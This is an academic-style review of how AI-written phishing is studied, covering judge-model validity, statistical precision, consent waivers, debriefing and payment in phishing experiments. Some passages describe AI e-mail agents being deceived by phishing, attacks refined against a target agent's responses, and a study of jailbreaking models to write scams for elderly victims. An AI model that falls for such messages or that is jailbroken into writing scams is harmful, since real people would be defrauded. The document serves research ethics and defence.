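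The judge models in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* scored even better, but their score means less than it seems to. Three models voted on eight yes-or-no questions about each e-mail, and no model judged its own writing. On a sample of 150 e-mails, the vote matched the agreed answers of two human annotators on 97.75% of 1,200 labels. But across the full set, the judges answered yes about 90% of the time, averaged over the five models. If the sample was similar, a judge that always answered yes would have matched about 90% of the labels. The questions were also mainly about whether an e-mail had certain features, such as personal details or an identifiable sender, so agreement on the answers doesn't show whether the e-mail would fool its target.

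Other researchers have modelled simulated victims in more detail. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025), the victims have personality traits, so researchers can study which traits make them easier to manipulate. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) puts attackers inside a simulated company email network, where recipients respond according to their personas and past correspondence. PhishSim, a framework described in *AgentPhishing* (2026), checks whether the victim submitted its credentials within the simulation. That is firmer evidence than a judge's opinion, but a model giving up a made-up password is still evidence about the model rather than about people.

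How easily a model is deceived depends heavily on its instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet spotted every phishing e-mail in the test by Heiding and colleagues, but *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that AI e-mail agents could fail more than 97% of the time under instructions optimised to make them fail, while people in controlled simulations fail roughly 9% to 20% of the time. Anyone who uses a model as a simulated victim therefore also decides, through its instructions, how easily it will be deceived.

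When the real target is a model, researchers don't need to ask whether a person would have responded the same way. People now let AI agents handle their e-mail, and *AgentPhishing* tests whether these agents detect phishing and whether they comply with malicious requests.

Simulation carries its own ethical risk because someone could use a simulated victim to improve an attack thousands of times before any person saw the result. *AgentPhishing* already describes a method that repeatedly refines attacks using the target agent's responses. An IRB has nothing to review in such a test, so the design that is safest for participants may also receive the least outside scrutiny.

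### What a warning changes

The main objection to disclosed tests is that people who expect a trick behave differently, and experimental evidence supports it. In *Phishing for the Truth*, 117 people played a role and managed 50 e-mails, but only half knew that the study was about phishing. Those who knew handled the phishing e-mails significantly better and took longer to decide. *The design of phishing studies* also reports on 117 participants, half of them informed, and *Why do some people manage phishing e‐mails better than others?* reports the same advantage for informed participants. The three papers may well describe a single experiment, so they should not count as three confirmations.

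This evidence shows the direction of the bias, but it does not provide a factor for converting the rate measured in a disclosed test into the rate expected in a covert one. Any such factor would depend on the people tested, the messages and the wording of the warning.

*Phishing for the Truth* also found that informed participants became better at telling phishing from genuine mail, rather than just calling more e-mails phishing. This weakens the comparison with a bathroom scale that adds two kilos to every reading, which assumes that a warning makes people equally wary of everything. People who look harder find more mistakes, so a warning probably reduces the success of a clumsy message more than that of a polished one, and a disclosed test may exaggerate the gap between them. This is another reason for caution about the large difference between AI-written e-mails and reported scams in *Context-Aware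 Spear Phishing*. The e-mail survey is less exposed to this problem because one model wrote all of its messages.

There is also evidence that comparisons made in the laboratory hold in real life. In Hakim (2020), people rated how suspicious e-mails seemed in a laboratory task, and the phishing e-mails that had worked better in the real world also deceived more of them. *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti Phishing Training* (Kumaraguru, 2008) reports that training which had worked in the laboratory also protected employees of a Portuguese company against simulated attacks. Because this result compares trained with untrained people, it supports comparisons between messages only indirectly.

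Personalisation also had a similar effect in disclosed and real tests. In the disclosed survey, moving from the least to the most personal detail multiplied the raw odds of a click by about 1.6. Among university staff in Braunschweig with public information online, AI personalisation multiplied the odds of a real click by about 1.9. The click rates for personalised messages were far apart, at 43% in the survey and 10% in Braunschweig. Two studies are weak evidence, especially since they varied personalisation in different ways, but these results are what one would expect if disclosure distorts click rates more than comparisons between messages.

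A simulated inbox can restore some realism without using anyone's real inbox. Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025), in *URL Inspection Tasks*, had 2,673 people play employees of a fictitious company and gave them 15 minutes to work through a mix of harmless and phishing e-mails. The consent form described a test of a new e-mail interface, and participants learned the true purpose afterwards. In the control group, 74% of phishing attempts succeeded. When participants had to complete a small task that made them inspect the link, the figure fell to 35%.

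Participants were told to click the link in any e-mail that contained one unless it looked suspicious. Clicking was therefore the normal way to complete the task, so the 74% does not measure how gullible the public is. The fall to 35% is more informative because both groups had the same instructions.

Disclosed online surveys also lose realism because they routinely exclude inattentive participants. Lain and colleagues point to inattention as one of the main reasons phishing works. Francia and colleagues screened out six people who failed an attention check and excluded two who finished in under ten minutes. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* accepted only people who had completed more than 1,000 earlier tasks with an approval rate of at least 95%. *Careless Participants Are Essential for Our Phishing Study* (2021) warns that removing careless people from phishing research may lead to partly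 wrong conclusions. Researchers could easily reduce this problem by reporting results both with and without such participants.

### How precise a rate is

A covert test removes the error caused by participants knowing about the test, but it doesn't reduce the error from testing only a few people.

Suppose that 12 of 108 people click, as happened in one test on older volunteers. The observed rate is 11.1%, but another 108 people from the same population would probably give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, has these limits:

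[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of people and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 12 clicks among 108 people, the first two terms sum to 0.1289, the part after the ± sign is 0.0619 and the divisor is 1.0356. The lower limit is therefore (0.1289 − 0.0619) ÷ 1.0356, or 6.5%, and the upper limit is (0.1289 + 0.0619) ÷ 1.0356, or 18.4%. Over many repeated studies, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

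The same formula gives very different results for two covert tests, the automated AI group in the experiment by Heiding and colleagues (14 of 26) and the Braunschweig staff who received AI-personalised messages (330 of 3,177):

| Clicked | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 108 | 11.1% | 6.5% to 18.4% |
| 14 of 26 | 53.8% | 35.5% to 71.2% |
| 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | 9.4% to 11.5% |

With 26 people, the true rate could be anywhere from just over a third to 70%. To estimate a rate near 54% to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 380 people in that group alone. This weakens the case for small covert tests. They raise the ethical problem of deception without producing a reliable rate, which is the main thing a disclosed test cannot provide.

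Disclosed tests can be imprecise too. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* collected 15 ratings for each type of attack and calculated that a rate of 1 in 15 would have a margin of 12.6 percentage points. That puts the lower limit below zero, which is impossible for a rate. The Wilson formula gives a range of 1.2% to 29.8%, which is too wide for firm conclusions about any single type of attack.

Disclosed designs have an advantage for comparisons because each person can judge messages from both sources. In the text-message study by Francia and colleagues, 25 people gave 300 judgements, and the margin of error on the difference between GPT-4 and the students was just under 10 points. The covert comparison of AI with human experts by Heiding and colleagues used 50 people in two separate groups and had a margin of about 28 points. Even the smaller margin was too wide to settle whether GPT-4 and the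 students differed. Francia and colleagues calculate that they would need about 100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 6.7 points, and about 165 for a difference of 5 points. Recruiting that many volunteers for a disclosed test mostly requires money.

Even precise rates cannot be ranked across studies. The intervals for 12 of 108 and 14 of 26 do not overlap, so chance probably does not explain the gap between 11% and 54%. But the two groups received different messages in different circumstances, so the gap does not show that older people are harder to fool than university recruits. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people. The 10% among staff who had been through phishing training, the 43% in the disclosed survey and the 74% in the role play cannot be ranked for the same reason. To find out whether older people are easier to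 deceive than students, researchers would have to send both groups the same messages under the same conditions.

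## Consent when the purpose of a study is withheld

The volunteers in the 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues agreed to receive marketing e-mails based on their background, and the researchers then sent them scams. It is unclear whether they had consented to that. They knew they were in a study and expected e-mails with links, and the scams put them in little danger because the links were harmless. But people consent only to what they have been told about, and a person who is happy to look at advertisements for a gift card may not want researchers to find out how easily a scam fools them.

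William & Mary, an American university, tells its researchers in *Incomplete Disclosure & Deception* that deception must not raise the risks beyond what participants would have agreed to if fully informed. This sensibly limits the risk, but it does not account for people who would accept that risk and still object to being deceived.

### When a board may waive or alter consent

Under the Common Rule, researchers normally have to explain a study's purpose and procedures and describe its foreseeable risks. An IRB may waive consent altogether. It may also approve an alteration, meaning a consent process that omits or changes some of the usual elements. Under the current text in the eCFR, the board can do either only if it finds and documents that:

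- the study involves no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver or alteration;
- if they use identifiable private information, they could not practicably work without the identities;
- the waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare;
- whenever appropriate, the subjects will receive further relevant information afterwards.

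A cover story and authorised deception both count as alterations, since participants agree to something. Testing people without asking them takes a full waiver.

A harmless test e-mail can usually pass as minimal risk, but the risk depends on the study's design. Researchers who recruit volunteers can turn away anyone in acute distress, as Gressel and colleagues did before their week-long study of chats with an undisclosed AI. When consent is waived, nobody screens the recipients, so the message may reach someone who lost their savings to a scam last month.

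It is harder to show that a study would be impracticable if participants knew its purpose. Salah El-Din (2012), in *To Deceive or Not to Deceive! Ethical Questions in Phishing Research*, quotes the Belmont Report's distinction between disclosure that would invalidate a study and disclosure that would merely inconvenience the investigator. A team has a good case for withholding the purpose only if it needs the click rate itself, rather than a comparison between messages.

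A team that withholds a study's purpose still has to justify how much it hides. If it wants to use a cover story, it should explain why authorised deception, in which volunteers are told that the description is incomplete, would not work. It could test this by telling only half of its volunteers. If it wants a full waiver of consent, it should explain why a general announcement would spoil the results. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz argue in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* (2006) that participants must be unaware of the study "or at the very least, of their own participation". Their view would still allow a university to announce that a phishing study will run this year, without naming the participants or the dates.

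Researchers can easily meet the condition about identities while they are sending the messages, because they can't send a personal message to someone they can't identify. The condition is harder to meet afterwards, because click rates can be studied without names, as the anonymous click data from Braunschweig show.

The condition about rights and welfare cannot mean that every waiver violates a right to consent, because then no board could grant one. The psychologist Peter Finn and the computer scientist Markus Jakobsson interpreted it narrowly in a 2007 article, arguing that waiving consent does not violate a personal right under the regulations and that nobody has an absolute right to know the truth. The internet research group CAIDA quotes the passage at length in *ethical phishing experiments have to lie?* (2009). A board that agrees will look for concrete losses, such as a loss of privacy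 or of standing at work. The risk at work is small for volunteers recruited on a campus but may be large for employees if their employer can see who clicked.

Alterations have a further limit that waivers lack. A board may let researchers leave out the purpose of a study, but it may not change the general requirements for consent. One of these is that people receive the information "that a reasonable person would want to have" to decide whether to take part. A reasonable person would probably want to know that the promised marketing e-mails are simulated scams. Researchers can reply that they hide this because knowing it would change how people read the e-mails, and that it would hardly change who joins. They could check the second claim by describing the whole study to a separate group from the same population and asking who would take part. Authorised deception fits the requirement better,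 because people who object to being deceived can refuse.

A full waiver removes the general requirements as well. Read strictly, the rule may therefore make it easier to phish people who agreed to nothing than to mislead volunteers, which is hard to defend as a way of respecting people. The waiver conditions have also been difficult to apply. In 2013, SACHRP reported that IRBs struggled to interpret whether and how the criteria allowed a full waiver.

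### The exemption for brief and harmless studies

Some studies need no waiver because the Common Rule exempts "benign behavioral interventions" on adults who agree in advance. These interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, and they must be unlikely to cause significant lasting harm. The examples in the eCFR text are playing an online game, solving puzzles in noisy conditions and deciding how to split a small sum of cash with someone.

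The exemption also limits researchers to collecting spoken or written responses, including data entry, or audiovisual recordings. They must record the data without identifying participants, or be able to show that a leak would not expose participants to legal liability or harm their finances, jobs or reputation. If they can do neither, the IRB does a limited privacy review.

The exemption covers deception only if participants agreed to it in advance. A study that uses a cover story without that agreement does not qualify, however harmless it is, and neither does one with waived consent. Authorised deception can qualify, so a survey in which people rate e-mails would fit if the consent page included a notice that the study description was incomplete. A live test e-mail is more doubtful, since a logged click is hardly a written response, and a week of conversation is not brief. A study that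 does not qualify can still go ahead if the board approves it under the ordinary rules. Oregon State University, in *Research Involving Deception*, encourages its researchers to consider a prospective consent process where appropriate, even for studies that need an alteration of consent.

### The Indiana University experiment

The best-documented case of waived consent predates language models. In April 2005, two graduate students at Indiana University tested whether people are more likely to fall for phishing that seems to come from a friend. Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005, *Social Phishing*) crawled social networking sites, built a database of tens of thousands of relationships and matched it with the university's address book to find students aged 18 to 24.

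Researchers sent 487 students a short message that appeared to come from a friend, and sent 94 others the same message from an invented person with a university address. The message linked to a page outside the university's domain that asked for the student's university username and password. The page checked the password against the university's login system but did not store it. Of the students whose message appeared to come from a friend, 349 (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 (16%) of those who got it from the invented person.

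The study involved more deception than these results required. Anyone who logged in saw a false notice that the server was overloaded and they should try again later, which let the researchers count how many people kept believing the page was real. Some visited it more than 80 times. A coding error garbled the message sent to another 260 students, so the researchers deceived them without getting the planned comparison.

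The university's Human Subjects Committee found the collection of public data exempt from oversight, but gave the phishing attack a full review and waived consent for it. Its chair, Finn, told the campus newspaper, the Indiana Daily Student, that the committee had considered whether the risk exceeded that of an ordinary day, whether the study needed surprise, how the lack of consent would affect people, and whether they would get a proper debriefing (*'Phishing' experiment attracts national debate about ethics of study*, 2005). These questions correspond closely to the waiver conditions of the time, which did not yet include the one about identities.

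The researchers sent the debriefing e-mail on the last day of the experiment, with a link to an anonymous blog for comments. According to the published version of *Social Phishing*, the study had 1,731 participants, including the 810 people whose addresses the researchers had used as false senders. The campus support centre received 30 complaints (1.7%), and the researchers excluded the seven people (0.4%) who asked to be excluded. Most of the 440 blog posts supported the experiment.

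The blog is weak evidence of what participants thought. Early in the week, the Indiana Daily Student counted more than 40 comments and described most of them as furious (*Students go 'phishing' for user info*, 2005). Slashdot, a popular technology site, then linked to the blog and brought in readers who had not been phished, some of whom insulted the students who had complained. In slides also titled *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues report that they directly received 28 upset or complaining messages and at least 13 positive ones. People with a grievance are more likely to write, so these messages do not show that most participants were angry either.

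The small number of withdrawals is also hard to interpret. Some people may have been content, while others may have thought withdrawing was pointless once the deception was over. No one on the blog admitted entering a password, though hundreds of people had, so we may know least about the feelings of those the experiment fooled.

Some of the clearest harm fell on the supposed senders of the scam messages, who had not received a scam themselves. One student learned from a friend that her address was sending strange messages, and the university's IT service told her it might be a virus. The researchers had coordinated with the university's IT policy and security offices, but the support staff did not know about the experiment. A university security officer suggested the researchers probably wanted the support centre to react normally. *Social Phishing* acknowledges that some of these people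 may have changed their passwords or installed antivirus software unnecessarily, and that the timing near the end of the semester may have added to students' stress.

### Resnik and Finn's four conditions

In 2018, Finn and the bioethicist David Resnik set out when such experiments are acceptable. They concede that realistic phishing experiments depart from widely accepted consent requirements and involve deception. But phishing does great damage, and realistic experiments can produce knowledge that helps prevent it. Researchers may therefore run them, Resnik and Finn argue, if they meet four conditions:

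- They minimise the risks.
- They protect confidentiality and privacy.
- They give potential participants a chance to opt out before the research begins.
- They debrief people after their participation ends.

Using a harmless link and logging clicks anonymously does much to meet the conditions on risk and privacy. The opt-out goes beyond what the Common Rule requires, because a waiver normally lets researchers start without telling anyone. An organisation would have to announce that a study was coming and let people opt out. Those who stayed in would have had a chance to refuse, though they would not have given informed consent.

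An opt-out has practical drawbacks. Many people ignore announcements, so their silence is weak evidence of consent. Those who opt out may differ from those who stay, which would bias the results. Resnik and Finn suggest research comparing opt-in with opt-out recruitment to measure this bias. The announcement also makes people somewhat more alert, though differences between messages were still visible in Braunschweig despite the warning.

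Resnik and Finn want a study to be large enough to detect an effect but small enough for the researchers to debrief participants in person. With some effort, a team could debrief a few hundred people this way, but not a workforce of several thousand.

Resnik and Finn regard social phishing as more problematic than the experiments they defend, because it involves both the recipient and the friend being impersonated without their consent. The Indiana experiment also gave people no chance to opt out beforehand. It is therefore not the kind of experiment Finn now defends, although his committee approved it.

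Critics who object on grounds of autonomy, a person's right to decide what happens to them, would reject even an experiment that met all four conditions. In their view, deception takes a decision away from someone, which is wrong even when the risk of harm is low. The slides by Jagatic and colleagues list a version of this complaint, that the committee should not have waived consent because doing so violated the participants' right to ethical treatment.

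Filippo Menczer, a professor who worked on the Indiana study, compared the study to an experiment on whether passers-by will help someone who seems to have a heart attack in the street. That experiment wouldn't work if the passers-by knew about it. The comparison supports some covert research, but the Indiana study impersonated people its subjects knew, which the actor in the street does not do. The comparison also shows only that asking for consent would ruin the experiment. A critic concerned with autonomy can accept that and still conclude that researchers should not run it.

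The disagreement is about whether deceiving people is wrong when it leaves them no worse off. If it isn't, a harmless test e-mail followed by a good explanation is easy to justify. If it is, authorised deception is the only one of the three designs that is clearly acceptable, because participants have chosen to let the researchers mislead them.

### What a debriefing can repair

Researchers often treat debriefing as making up for the missing consent. *Honesty in Human Subject Research* (2024) cites four purposes for it: correcting false beliefs, easing distress, justifying the deception to participants, and letting them withdraw their data. The paper objects that nobody can consent to a deception after it has happened. Withdrawing data stops researchers from using it, but the participant has already taken part in an experiment they might have refused to join.

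This objection is sound as far as consent goes, but some studies don't clearly separate consent from debriefing. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention*, a 2026 phishing experiment on 819 hospital staff in Norway, lists informed consent and the debriefing together as measures taken during the launch of the simulated attack. Consent given at a debriefing can cover the use of someone's data, but not a message they have already received.

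Finn and Jakobsson raised a different concern in 2007, that debriefing might do more harm than the phishing. They had in mind a study in which Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz sent eBay users messages that imitated the site's own. The link led to the real eBay, and the researchers learned only that someone had logged in. They never saw a password. The Indiana committee let them skip the debriefing. According to the university's release, *More Internet users may be taking phishing bait than thought* (2006), debriefing was the only step judged capable of harming anyone, because people might feel embarrassed or wrongly conclude that the researchers had their details.

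Some boards still accept this reasoning. Guidance from Radford University in Virginia allows researchers to omit a debriefing that may cause more harm than the deception. But CAIDA objected that the argument defeats itself, because it treats the fact that people would be upset to learn of the deception as a reason to deceive them completely. The same reasoning would excuse hiding any study that its participants would resent, and the excuse would grow stronger with their resentment. People who are never told of a study also cannot complain about it, withdraw from it or learn from it.

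A better debriefing can usually address the specific harms that Finn and Jakobsson feared. *Informing, simulating experience, or both* reports a field experiment at a Dutch ministry in which all employees received an explanation the day after their last phishing e-mail. The explanation described the study's purpose and design and how their data was protected, and told them that they would face no consequences for entering personal details. Embarrassment is harder to prevent, so researchers who expect it have a reason to reconsider the deception too.

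The argument for not debriefing participants is weakest when the deception is long. Without a debriefing, participants in the week of chats run by Gressel and colleagues would have continued to believe that a fictitious friend was real.

### Two studies of company staff

Employers run phishing drills without asking employees for consent, and researchers can build experiments into these drills. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, did this at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing e-mails to each of 14,733 people, whom it had divided into groups on the researchers' advice. About a quarter of them (3,747) did something dangerous at least once, such as entering a password.

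Staff knew in general that the company ran such drills, but they did not consent to the study and received no debriefing. Half of them saw a training page if they fell for a message. The other half was a comparison group, and nobody told them if they had failed. The researchers did not apply to an IRB, because they received only anonymised data and their institution did not require approval for analysing it.

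The researchers defend the study by arguing that staff already receive real phishing and that the drills were part of an existing programme. They acknowledge that such experiments can waste employees' time and create distrust, but consider the scientific value worth it. That value was considerable, because the study found that the training page, a common industry practice, failed to make people more resilient and may have made them more vulnerable. But the existing programme justifies only the e-mails that staff would have received anyway. It is no reason for not telling everyone about the experiment once it was over. The study also did some actual harm. One planned message, which imitated a fraud in the chief executive's name, caused confusion, and the company cancelled it.

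Three of the same researchers took more care in a later study. For *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues sent three simulated phishing e-mails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. An IRB approved the study and waived consent. Afterwards, the company's IT security team sent a debriefing e-mail, and participants had 60 days to withdraw their data, which 14 (0.3%) did.

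The waiver rested partly on the claim that failing a test had no negative consequences, which some participants might dispute. In three of the nine groups, employees who failed received a warning e-mail copied to their manager, and a second failure led to compulsory training. Across those groups, 414 people failed at least once. The researchers considered the training a light repercussion, but a manager's opinion can matter to an employee even without a formal penalty.

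The researchers also interviewed 25 of the roughly 200 employees the company had invited. Those interviewed generally felt positive about phishing tests, which the staff had been used to for years. Some had mistaken the tests for real attacks that the IT department had stopped, the kind of false belief that a clear debriefing should correct.

Neither company study meets Resnik and Finn's condition of a chance to opt out beforehand, and nor do the two large university experiments:

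| Study | People | Opt-out beforehand | Debriefing for everyone | Withdrew afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana University, 2005 | 1,731 | No | Yes | 7 |
| Company study, 2019–2020 | 14,733 | No | No | No procedure reported |
| Company study, 2021 | 4,554 | No | Yes | 14 |
| TU Braunschweig | 7,741 | No | Yes | Impossible, as the data were anonymous |

### Profiles of participants and their colleagues

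Spear phishing studies also collect information about people, often before anyone has consented. The Indiana students did this without AI, using an ordinary web crawler to gather their database of friendships. But a crawler of that kind copies lists, while a language model can read any page about a person, combine what it finds and turn it into a message. The labour involved used to limit how many detailed profiles a study could build, but now researchers have to set that limit themselves.

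Studies differ in whether they get consent before searching for personal information. Heiding and colleagues searched only after volunteers had signed up and learned that the team would use their background. Czybik and colleagues searched for all 7,741 staff without asking, and found information on 600 people who then received only a generic message. The Common Rule lets a review board approve some data collection without consent for screening and recruitment. Finding out who has a public profile might count as screening, but using that profile to write a scam goes beyond it.

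Researchers often reply that the information was public. Under the eCFR definitions, private information is what people reveal where they can reasonably expect not to be observed, or what they provide for a specific purpose and expect to stay private. The rule also exempts secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. But a study is exempt only if all its work with human subjects falls within the exempt categories. A project that searches for public information about people in order to phish them is therefore not exempt as a whole, although the search might be if the researchers submitted it separately, as the Indiana team did. A board that receives separate applications for the search and the phishing should judge them together.

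The definitions fit less well when a model infers something new about a person. From a few public posts, it might conclude that the person is looking for another job, which they never published and would not want an employer to read. The Common Rule covers researchers who "generate" identifiable private information, and it requires federal agencies to review at least every four years which technologies do so. But it defines private information by how a person behaved or shared it, so it is unclear whether an inference counts. The profile may also be wrong, for example because the model has mixed in facts about someone with the same name.

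Whatever the rule requires, researchers can reduce these risks by asking permission before they search, collecting only what the message needs and deleting the profile soon after. Running the model on their own hardware, as Czybik and colleagues did, avoids sending the profile to an outside company. Data protection law may impose further duties.

Colleagues whose names are used as senders are easier to overlook than recipients because they receive no message. Under the Common Rule, a coworker whose name comes from a public web page is probably not a human subject. The Indiana researchers nevertheless counted the supposed senders as participants, sent them the debriefing and let them withdraw, which is a better precedent than ignoring them. A study can also invent the colleague, but this changes what it measures. In the Indiana study, far fewer recipients fell for messages from an invented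 sender than for messages in a real friend's name.

If researchers need to write a message in the name of the recipient's real colleague, they can ask the colleague first. The experiment depends on the recipient not knowing about it, but the colleague can know everything and agree to keep quiet. The usual reason for waiving consent, that asking would ruin the result, therefore hardly applies to the colleague.

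## Payment, claimed benefits and participants at higher risk

Participants in these studies usually get something in return, such as a few dollars or advice on spotting scams. Whether the return is fair depends partly on what the payment is for. SACHRP's 2019 recommendations distinguish four purposes. Reimbursement covers a participant's costs, such as travel, and compensation is for time and effort. Appreciation is a small token of thanks. An incentive goes beyond what fairness requires, to persuade people to join a study or stay in it.

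Ethics boards have mostly worried about paying too much. In SACHRP's view, an offer raises concerns about undue influence if it is likely to stop people from properly considering a study's risks, and incentives are the only kind of payment likely to do that. It gives the example of two people who need money. One asks about the risks and joins despite still worrying about them, while the other doesn't want to hear about them. Money influences both decisions, but SACHRP objects only in the second case.

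The opposite worry is that researchers pay too little. In *Pursuing Fair and Just Compensation for Research Participants*, an open letter with 64 signatories, Abadie, Anderson and colleagues (2025) argue that undue influence is rare among adults who can consent for themselves, while underpayment is far more common. They say that a low ceiling on payment leaves the burdens of research to people poor enough to accept low pay. David Resnik, who with Finn set out the four conditions for covert phishing experiments, signed the letter. It is mainly about clinical trials, some of which pay several thousand dollars. Five dollars is very unlikely to make anyone overlook the risks of a phishing study, so underpayment is the more realistic problem here.

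Deception complicates both worries. SACHRP asks whether participants have thought about the risks, but volunteers who are given a cover story cannot fully do so. Abadie and colleagues recommend improving the consent process instead of cutting payment, but a team that hides its purpose can only partly follow that advice. A board uneasy about such a study should therefore examine the deception, because lowering the fee would not remove it.

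### What studies have paid

Payments have been small. *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018) paid the least of the studies that give a figure. It tested whether a warning label stops people from clicking on e-mails with forged sender addresses.

| Study | Payment | What participants agreed to | What the researchers held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francia and colleagues, e-mail survey | $5 | Rating simulated phishing e-mails | Nothing |
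| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | $5 gift card or $5 to charity | Receiving marketing e-mails | The e-mails were scams, and the team logged clicks |
| Hu and Wang, live test | $0.50 | A survey on e-mail habits | A false e-mail would follow ten days later |
| Gressel and colleagues | A modest honorarium | A week of chats with two people | One of the two was an AI |
| Tests on employees at work | Nothing beyond wages | Usually nothing | When the messages would come, and often the research itself |

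Francia and colleagues, the only researchers in the table who hid nothing from participants, paid less per hour than they had planned. They expected their survey to take 20 minutes, which would have made the $5 fee equal to $15 an hour. The median participant took about 30.5 minutes and so earned about $9.80 an hour. A team can fix this by topping up the fee once it sees how long people need.

Another 67 people started the survey but timed out or did not finish. SACHRP holds that compensation should build up in proportion to the time a participant gives, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes the same position in *Payment and Reimbursement to Research Subjects* (2018). On that principle, someone who gave up after 15 minutes had already earned part of the fee.

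Part payment matters more in a long study. Gressel and colleagues ran a week of chats that took participants at least three and a half hours in total, and ten of the 32 people who enrolled left early. If a study like this paid only at the end, participants would have a financial reason to continue a friendship that had begun to trouble them.

Hu and Wang made payment part of the deception. They recruited 488 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid them straight after a short survey so that they would think the study was over. Ten days later, the researchers sent a false message in the marketplace's name to the 355 whose e-mail settings allowed tracking. Of these, 180 opened it and 78 clicked. The researchers waited another 20 days before explaining the study and asking for consent. People who refused could keep their full payment, though nobody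 had withdrawn when the paper was submitted.

Letting participants keep the 50 cents was right, because otherwise they would have lost money by saying no. But that payment was for the survey, so the researchers paid nothing for the phishing test. They also chose a sender that some participants may have relied on for income, which could make a false message more worrying than one from a stranger.

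It is hard to say what a deceived participant has been paid for. SACHRP describes compensation as covering participants' time and their acceptance of the study's burdens, but people cannot accept a burden they do not know about. The $5 from Heiding and colleagues may have been a fair price for reading a marketing e-mail, but the volunteers had no chance to say how much they would want for being the target of a scam. The payment makes more sense as a token of appreciation, especially when it went to the Against Malaria Foundation instead of the participant. Abadie and colleagues also criticise gift cards, because people who need cash have to go to the trouble of converting them.

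Researchers could offer a further payment at the debriefing to acknowledge the deception. They would have to give it to everyone, including those who withdraw their data, or they would be paying people to consent after the fact. Authorised deception largely avoids this problem, because volunteers know beforehand that researchers are withholding something and can decide whether the fee is worth it.

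*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a year-long programme that sent employees more than 13,000 test e-mails, all in working hours, so the recipients read them on paid time. Their wages covered that time, but employees may not regard being a research subject as part of their job. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees research on people, warns that employees may fear for their performance reviews or promotion if they refuse to take part, a fear that extra pay would not remove.

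### Why payment does not count as a benefit

An ethics board must weigh a study's risks against its benefits. The FDA treats payment as a recruitment incentive and excludes it from this assessment, and OHRP likewise holds that boards should not use payment to offset risks. If payment counted as a benefit, researchers could make a dangerous study acceptable by raising the fee, and the people most likely to join would be those who needed the money most. SACHRP therefore wants boards to decide whether a study is acceptable before they consider the payment. Participants can still weigh payment against risk for themselves, and OHRP accepts compensation for risk as a legitimate reason to join.

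Learning to spot scams can be a real benefit of taking part. Exaggerating this benefit can make a risky study look better than it is. OHRP asks researchers to state known benefits accurately and to say which benefits are uncertain.

Heiding and colleagues were less cautious. They wrote that participants had improved their protection against phishing and that all of them had benefited. They inferred this from the advice they had sent out, but sending advice doesn't show that anyone learned from it.

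### Whether a test scam teaches anything

The best recent evidence comes from *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns at a large research university. Between June 2016 and February 2020, the university sent 192,840 test e-mails to 19,341 employees. Anyone who clicked saw a page of advice straight away. Of those who clicked on one test e-mail, 20% clicked on the next one they received, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked.

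These figures do not show that the advice failed, because only people who clicked saw it, and those people may be busier or less careful than their colleagues. Hydari and colleagues used two corrections to separate the effect of clicking and seeing the advice from existing differences between people.

One correction gives more weight to unexpected behaviour. In its simplest form, the weight for a person who clicked is the overall click rate divided by the rate predicted from that person's record. The overall rate was about 12.5%, so a click would count 2.5 times if the person's predicted rate was 5%, and about 0.3 times if it was 40%. People who did not click are weighted in the same way. After weighting, the two groups have similar histories, which makes them easier to compare. The other correction adjusts for lasting differences between employees, such as technical skill.

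Most of the repeated clicking reflected these lasting differences. But clicking and seeing the advice still raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The effect was stronger when the next e-mail used similar methods of persuasion. At the top of that range, the experience also raised the chance of reporting the next message by 0.8 percentage points.

Pages framed around emotions or mental shortcuts, and pages that encouraged people to report suspicious messages, could largely remove the increase in clicking, while pages that marked the warning signs in the e-mail made it slightly worse. People who engaged with the advice were still more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that a mistake without consequences may make people bolder, though people who read such pages may also differ from those who close them.

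The university showed a page to everyone who clicked, so this study cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of making a harmless mistake. The 15-month company study by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun did separate the two, and its training page did not help either. However, Kumaraguru's earlier evaluation at a Portuguese company, from 2008, found that training protected staff. On balance, researchers can say that participants might learn something but have no good reason to promise that they will.

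Heiding and colleagues' debriefing was longer than a pop-up page and went to everyone, including people who had not clicked, so it may well have helped. But they could have sent the same advice to people they had never deceived. The deception adds only the experience of having been a target, and the recent evidence casts doubt on whether that experience helps. Showing that it does would take another round of test scams, with the same problems of consent.

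### The study of older volunteers

The claim that participants benefit matters most when they have the most to lose. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing on older people because fraud costs them so much. The paper cites FBI figures in which Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 for each of the roughly 147,000 victims.

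The researchers recruited 108 volunteers through a large seniors' community in southern California and a seniors' computer club in the north of the state. Steve Stecklow, a Reuters journalist, helped with the recruitment and the interviews. Reuters and the researchers exchanged no money. An IRB approved the study, and the volunteers agreed to take part in what the researchers called a "behavioral study on emails".

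Each person received one to three messages within a few days. Every message had its own link, so the researchers could see who opened it. Anyone who did went straight to a page with follow-up questions and a notice that they had taken part in a study.

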